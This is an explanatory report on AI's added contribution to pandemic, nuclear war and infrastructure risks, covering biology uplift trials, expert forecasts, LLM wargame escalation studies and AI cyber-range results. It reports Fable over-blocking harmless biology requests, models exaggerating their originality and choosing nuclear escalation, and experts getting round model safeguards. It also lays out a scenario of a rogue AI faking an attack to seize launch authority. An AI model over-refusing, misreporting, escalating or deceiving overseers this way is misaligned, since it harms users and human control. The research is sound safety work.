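Researchers still disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of an engineered pandemic, even after running experiments to measure it. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices without it. By contrast, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute about human-caused epidemics predicted up to a fivefold increase in risk.

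### From intent to pandemic

No known epidemic began with an AI-assisted attack, so researchers have no past cases to count. Instead, they study parts of the process an attacker would have to follow, which has five broad stages.

| Stage | How AI could matter |
|---|---|
| Forming the intent | An attack might seem achievable to people who would otherwise not try |
| Planning | AI can explain and combine published science |
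| Obtaining materials | AI can give advice, but suppliers can still refuse an order |
| Laboratory work | AI can suggest why an experiment failed, but a person usually has to do the work |
| Release and spread | AI could help an attacker plan, and help health officials detect the outbreak and develop vaccines |

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose AI raises someone's chance of producing a workable plan from 20% to 80%, and that person has a 5% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory. The chance of getting through both stages rises from 1% to 4%. If the person has no chance of succeeding in the laboratory, the overall chance stays at zero however good the plan is.

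### Tests of expert knowledge

AI has done best on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 expert-written questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, human experts scored 44% on questions about failed biology experiments, and the best models scored a little over 80%.

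A high score on a virology test is evidence of knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that its virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure the ability to misuse biology from beginning to end. The test also evaluates the model by itself, whereas the usual worry is about a person using a model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, either with AI or with the internet alone. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI alone often did better than the novices who used it, so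 some of them would have scored higher by copying its answers. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet. The difference in success rates is a smaller multiple. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

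### The 2025 laboratory trial

Carrying out a procedure is harder than describing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

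Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times. The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

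The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this calculation after the main analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but it uses much more of the data. A modest benefit seems more likely than none.

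Even the people who finished the tasks did not show that they could make a weapon, because the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks.

Other laboratory evidence is thin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a small pilot that compared novices using OpenAI's older o1 model with novices using only the internet. UK AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Its report gives no success rates, and the heavier users may simply have been more persistent. In the larger trial, Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier AI use and success at growing cells.

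### High scores and weak results

The test scores and the trial results can both be right. Experts write the test questions, so each one contains the relevant details in the correct technical terms. A novice may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer.

Laboratory work also requires "tacit knowledge", practical skill that is easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AI can examine photographs of an experiment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

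A reanalysis for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND casts doubt on some people's conclusion from the trial that tacit knowledge would keep novices from succeeding. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, 2026) examines participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. Many of the others had already failed at a step that required only a computer, and the AI had often given them bad advice.

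Developers can correct a model's bad advice much faster than a novice can acquire practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Zhang's and Hong's studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and Hong's participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The trial is therefore a poor guide to newer models, though it is good evidence about the ones it mainly tested.

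Other SecureBio scientists doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Over 90% of both groups in the trial failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, which is some evidence against this argument, but a determined attacker might have much longer.

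### How much the yearly risk rises

Experiments can measure success at a task, but estimating how that success affects the chance of an epidemic still requires judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table compares each of the experts' median estimates with the baseline, using figures from a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute.

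| Condition | Yearly risk | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards | 0.4% | 1.3 |

Experts estimated that if AI matched the best virologists, it would add 1.2 percentage points to biological risk, a fivefold increase that would make AI responsible for 80% of the resulting risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, it would add 0.95 points, and safeguards would remove 0.85 of those, or 89%. The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts considered these safeguards only for the influenza scenario,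 so the 89% doesn't apply to the fivefold increase.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar proportional increase for epidemics caused by a lone attacker. The yearly risk would rise almost sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, if AI both added ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack.

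Most participants behind the fivefold estimate had expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a yearly risk of about 1.5%. Yet in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 other superforecasters and experts, whom the institute surveyed about the laboratory trial, still gave a median estimate of 0.3% for 2028. The two groups may simply have held different views, or a test score may seem more alarming before a model achieves it.

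The second group had expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell only slightly, to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would put the risk at 0.7%. So they thought a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would little more than double the risk, which makes sense if attackers often fail at other stages.

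These forecasts cover accidental releases as well as attacks. If accidents accounted for 0.1 percentage points in both cases, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean that the risk of a deliberate attack had tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. A single multiplier for "human-caused" epidemics can therefore understate how much AI raises the risk of terrorism.

The forecasters' estimates differ by much more than any of these multipliers. In the second group's first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also be about 8,000 times as deadly as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. If a disaster that large would require a new pathogen and rarer expertise, help with making a known pathogen may add little to the risk.

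### Developers' assessments and safeguards

Anthropic's safety policy similarly distinguishes known weapons from new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

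Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, after an exercise with teams of experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's results. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed it. The request is reasonable because the company is judging its own product.

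The known cases of possible misuse also involve experts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases, all involving scientists. These cases suggest that trials with novices leave out an important group, trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and are better able to spot bad advice. They don't prove that anyone was building a weapon, because research that could support one may have a legitimate purpose.

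Anthropic offers its most capable model in two versions. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Such safeguards can also obstruct useful research. In August 2026 Anthropic made Fable block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had been blocking too many harmless ones, but Fable continued to block work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

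AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, but doing so was getting harder. For biological requests, an expert needed ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released six months later. Safeguards are much less effective on open-weight models, which people can download and modify to remove the protections. AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models may therefore do more to delay misuse than to prevent it.

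The 89% reduction in the forecast depends on stronger protection than this. The experts assumed that the most capable models would stay closed and resist users' attempts to trick them. The United States also lacks the DNA screening law. Federal rules there don't bind all private suppliers, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

### Human attackers and AI attackers

The trials compare people with and without AI, and the forecasts concern epidemics that people cause. This evidence supports treating AI as an amplifier, because most of the added risk would disappear if nobody wanted to use a pathogen as a weapon. The added risk belongs under pandemics or biological attacks, preferably with a note of how much AI contributes, because the British pandemic entry's likelihood band is so wide that the likelihood could rise by as much as the experts predicted and still fall within it.

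An AI attacker would act on its own goals rather than a human's. Uplift trials provide no evidence of how likely that is, but they provide a little evidence about ability. On Zhang's computer tasks, AI alone often outperformed novices using it, so an AI attacker might plan better than a novice with AI. It would have more trouble in the laboratory, where it would need people or machines to do the physical work, as in RAND's pathogen scenario.

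Refusing dangerous requests and vetting customers protect against a malicious user, but not against a model that pursues a harmful goal of its own. DNA screening, outbreak detection and vaccines would help in either case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) analyses misaligned AI as a separate threat, and AISI discusses loss of control separately from human misuse. A national risk register could do the same by listing biological attacks by people under pandemics and those by an AI under loss of control. The loss of control entry could then refer to the pandemic plan for the medical response.

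## What AI adds to the risk of nuclear war

Nuclear weapons already exist and nine governments control them, so AI is more likely to affect nuclear war through what those governments know, fear and decide than by helping someone make a weapon. Someone who wants to start a pandemic, by contrast, first has to make a pathogen. Researchers can't run trials of AI's effect on these governments like the ones they run in biology laboratories. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, because armed forces have only begun to adopt AI.

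### The ability to strike back

Nuclear deterrence requires each side to believe that it could strike back after an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that during the Cold War, either superpower could expect the other to destroy it if it attacked. Governments protect this "second-strike" ability by hiding weapons, mostly in submarines and on mobile missile launchers. A government that is confident that enough of these weapons would survive an attack can wait during a crisis and check what is happening. If it fears losing them, it has a reason to fire first.

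### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could make hidden weapons easier to find. Drones can watch mobile launchers for long periods, and algorithms may combine data from many sources fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker would destroy all four only 6% of the time. If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 80%, the attacker would destroy all four 41% of the time. The attacker would still probably face retaliation, but the defender would have much more reason to worry about losing all its submarines.

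Horowitz points out that after finding an enemy's mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once, send their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined several technologies and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound, could improve detection. Sanchez called the improvement evolutionary and judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects protection for submarines to improve faster than the threats to them.

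AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues instead that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. The disagreement may be partly about how much AI will speed up research, which naval experts are not especially well placed to predict. But however good the design for a sensor network, someone would still have to build it, power it and spread it across an ocean.

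A government's beliefs about whether its submarines can be tracked could matter as much as the facts. Horowitz argues that countries are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are more confident in their ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. A country that wrongly believed its submarines could be tracked might automate more of its warning and launch systems, so exaggerated claims about tracking could also do harm.

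### Warnings and advice

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. The system didn't use machine learning, but the incident shows how much can depend on a person's willingness to doubt a computer.

AI might recognise a real launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. However, developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, and an enemy might hack or fool it. Operators could also stop looking for errors in a system they trust, a tendency called "automation bias".

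Officers' doubt is valuable because false alarms can be much more common than real attacks. To use invented numbers, if an attack comes on one day in a million and a false alarm on one day in 10,000, an alarm is 100 times as likely to be false as real. If AI eliminated nine-tenths of the false alarms, an alarm would still be ten times as likely to be false. If officers then became ten times as likely to believe the improved system's alarms, they would pass on as many false alarms as before. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely, so an alarm deserves more weight, but a false alarm is also more dangerous.

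Horowitz gives reasons to expect armed forces to be cautious with AI. They test important systems strictly, want to keep control of their most destructive weapons and can train operators to resist automation bias. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would let AI make a launch decision, but they are less reassuring about AI that gives advice. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists tasks ranging from maintaining nuclear forces to planning their use and carrying out a launch order. AI that drafted the plans could influence a president's choice even if it had no connection to the missiles.

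### Faster conventional war

AI can help armed forces find targets and coordinate attacks faster than their opponents. A government losing a conventional war that quickly might fear it would have no time to decide carefully whether to use nuclear weapons. It could prepare to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack, or give commanders advance permission to launch. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Hypersonic missiles also shorten the time available, but Horowitz thinks AI adds another danger because people under pressure may leave the judgement to an algorithm.

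Nuclear planners have long had to consider rapid defeat, and their scenarios often begin with a conventional war going badly. A quick loss would not necessarily undermine deterrence. The danger of nuclear war is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since an attack on the conventional forces could look like an attack on the nuclear ones.

Autonomous weapons could speed up a war without causing a global catastrophe by themselves. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider swarms of them unlikely to kill a million people across several regions in the near term, because the weapons are still too expensive and hard to produce in sufficient numbers. They see a much higher potential for catastrophe where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons. In November 2026, countries at UN talks on AI weapons agreed to more talks but did not firmly commit to restricting the weapons,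 according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Deception in a crisis

AI could help someone falsely convince a government that an attack was coming. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a warning from experts, including former military officials, that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems. Someone might corrupt the data that an AI uses, or produce a convincing fake video of a general ordering a missile launch. A third party might do this to make two nuclear powers fight.

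A government can check such evidence against its own satellites and radar, or over a direct line to the other capital, and a forger would have to fool several of these at once. But leaders who expect forgeries may also dismiss a genuine offer to back down. Of the ways AI could add to the risk of nuclear war, this one has the least evidence behind it, and the danger depends largely on whether leaders have time to check.

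### Language models as national leaders

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a simulated crisis, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, copies of the same model played eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 possible actions. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1–0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers presented the study as a proof of concept, and the models are now very old.

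*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell.

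In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

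Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose an action that was already extreme, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase. Still, a safety test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained than it was.

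*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every model each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8–22%.

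Part of the apparent conflict between the two 2026 studies comes from what they count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the format. Payne's models faced an opponent who could punish restraint, and they were sometimes told that the opportunity might not come again. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical weapons in most of those games, while the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice test.

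The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Models recommended a nuclear threat or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models were especially aggressive when playing the United States. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

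These experiments are good evidence that a model's advice can change for reasons that should not matter. An official who asked once would not know that the same model might give the opposite advice a minute later. But the experiments are poor evidence of how likely a real government is to start a nuclear war, because no human leader took part in Payne's games, and real leaders have advisers, allies and families who might die. Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so their results can't show that AI is more aggressive than people. To estimate what AI adds, researchers would need to compare human teams making decisions with and without its advice, much as the biology trials did.

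### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites the agreement as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some form of this commitment. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

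The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state supported it.

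Four of the countries that voted against the resolution had already promised human control. The scope of their promises may partly explain their votes. A government that keeps humans in charge of the decision to launch can still use AI to detect attacks, interpret intelligence and draft options, whereas the resolution covers the whole command system. The United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president on nuclear use.

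None of these commitments specifies how much time or independent information a person needs. An officer with three minutes and a single AI-generated summary would technically be in control, but might have little basis for disagreeing with it. Other countries would also struggle to verify a promise about software inside a secret command system. Countries without nuclear weapons can do little more than urge the nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control, as 75 countries committed to abolishing them did in early December 2026 (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

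### When a system acts on its own

In all four channels, AI affects people who already have nuclear weapons by changing their information, their confidence or the time they have. The danger of nuclear war existed before modern AI and would remain without it. This favours counting AI as an amplifier of nuclear risk. Britain, for example, already scores the risk of a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and could record AI's contribution in that entry.

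Automated launch systems are harder to classify. By most accounts, the Soviet system Perimeter was designed to contact the military leadership if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out rockets that transmitted the order to fire. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that such systems can deter a first strike by making retaliation more certain, even if the country loses its leaders. A faulty system could start a war that no leader had chosen, but the result would still fit under nuclear war because people would have built the system, connected it to the weapons and accepted the risk.

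The amplifier view works less well for an AI that faked an attack to provoke a war in pursuit of its own goal. A person might still give the order to launch, but a promise of human control would offer little protection if the AI had deceived that person. Independent radar and more time to decide would help, as they would against a human hacker, but they would not stop the AI from trying something other than nuclear war. The wargames provide little evidence of how likely such a faked attack is, because the researchers gave the models authority to launch, while a rogue AI would have to seize it or trick someone who had it. This scenario belongs under loss of control, with nuclear weapons as one possible means.

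## What AI adds to the risk of infrastructure failure

AI can add to the risk of infrastructure failure in two ways. People can use it to attack power, water, payment and communications systems. Those systems can also come to depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so that one fault stops many of them at once, even without an attack. There is better evidence about AI's role in these attacks than about its role in pandemics or nuclear war, because attackers already use AI and governments count the incidents. The evidence about shared dependence comes mostly from ordinary software.

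### Attacks on real systems

In August 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write tools for attacking Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and monitor machinery. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that such tools require. The hackers disguised their scripts as monitoring software and searched for controllers that were open to the internet. The agencies thought the hackers were still scouting and preparing, so the case is better evidence of intent than of harm.

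Hostile states can also attack infrastructure without AI. Earlier that August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy systems, which Britain and the European Union blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off 500,000 people if it had worked. These accounts don't mention any use of AI, so both attacks are part of the baseline risk that AI adds to.

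Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant. Most successful attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws. In late November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers were using "agentic" frameworks, software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The designers meant these frameworks for testing an organisation's own security. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

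The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents were noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Three weeks earlier, officials had said they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. The two statements are compatible because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. AI-assisted attacks would then rise faster than attacks as a whole. The November warning is therefore good evidence that attackers are adopting AI, but weaker evidence of how much extra damage they are doing with it.

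More worryingly, the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone will use AI-powered malware to attack critical infrastructure in Britain with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) in effect describes AI as an amplifier, forecasting that it will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably not change their goals.

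### What models can do in tests

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, task length would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

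These figures come from short, self-contained tasks. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack:

| Range | What it simulates | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
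| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |

The first two results date from spring 2026, and later models may do better. The third is from December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

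The same article lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Human defenders might well have noticed an agent as noisy as those the NCSC describes. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

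An attacker who breaks into an electricity company's office network must still reach the machinery and understand how it works to cut the power. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning this kind of attack. Three of them produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 18–32%. A plan is much easier to produce than a working attack. Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems, and outsiders can't check its results because it didn't name the models. Still, the wide spread suggests that how much AI adds to the risk depends heavily on which model an attacker can get.

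Many attackers will use open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw one after its release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, so if the gap held, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear by about April 2027. AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

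### What defenders gain

System owners can use AI to find the same flaws that attackers use it to find. Large technology companies now repair hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) gives these figures in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, which also describes a British government pilot that used AI to search official networks. Officials planned a four-week trial, then extended it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical.

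The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them. Dave Chismon, one of its senior officials, is less optimistic about the near future. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), he argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, and that the attacker loses little when one fails. A defender's AI has no such signal and works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to check each important step, which slows the defence.

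Both views could be right if AI helps attackers first and defenders later. Infrastructure operators will probably be among the last defenders to benefit. Sabin reports that many are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their equipment can itself interrupt service.

Slow fixes become more dangerous as attackers speed up. Suppose a water company takes 60 days to install a published fix, and an attacker needs 50 days to work out from the fix how to exploit the flaw. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 5 days, the company is exposed for 55 days, even though its software has no more flaws than before. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thinks that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

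### Ten services and one supplier

The second effect does not require an attacker. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several systems that people expected to fail separately.

Suppose ten services, such as hospitals, banks and water companies, each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Now suppose that all ten rely on one supplier and fail only when it does.

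| | Independent | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year with at least one failure | 35 | 3.65 |
| Days a year with two or more failures | 1.6 | 3.65 |
| Days a year with all ten down | Practically none | 3.65 |
| Service-days lost each year | 36.5 | 36.5 |

Each service is equally reliable in both cases, so the total amount of lost service is the same. With the shared supplier, there are fewer days on which anything fails. But when one hospital's system fails, ambulances can go to another hospital, and when one bank's payments fail, people can use another bank's card. If everything fails on the same day, those alternatives are unavailable, so the harm may be far more than ten times that of a single failure.

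A large supplier will often be more reliable than the small ones it replaces. If it fails on 0.1% of days, each service has a tenth of its former outages, so every manager has a good reason to switch. But all ten services would then fail together about once every three years, which was practically impossible before, and no manager's own records would show that the other services failed at the same time.

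### July 2024 and a shared AI model

The outage behind Britain's "digital resilience failure" entry began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed the Windows computers that installed it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries had trouble on the same day because they used the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand, and some organisations needed days to recover.

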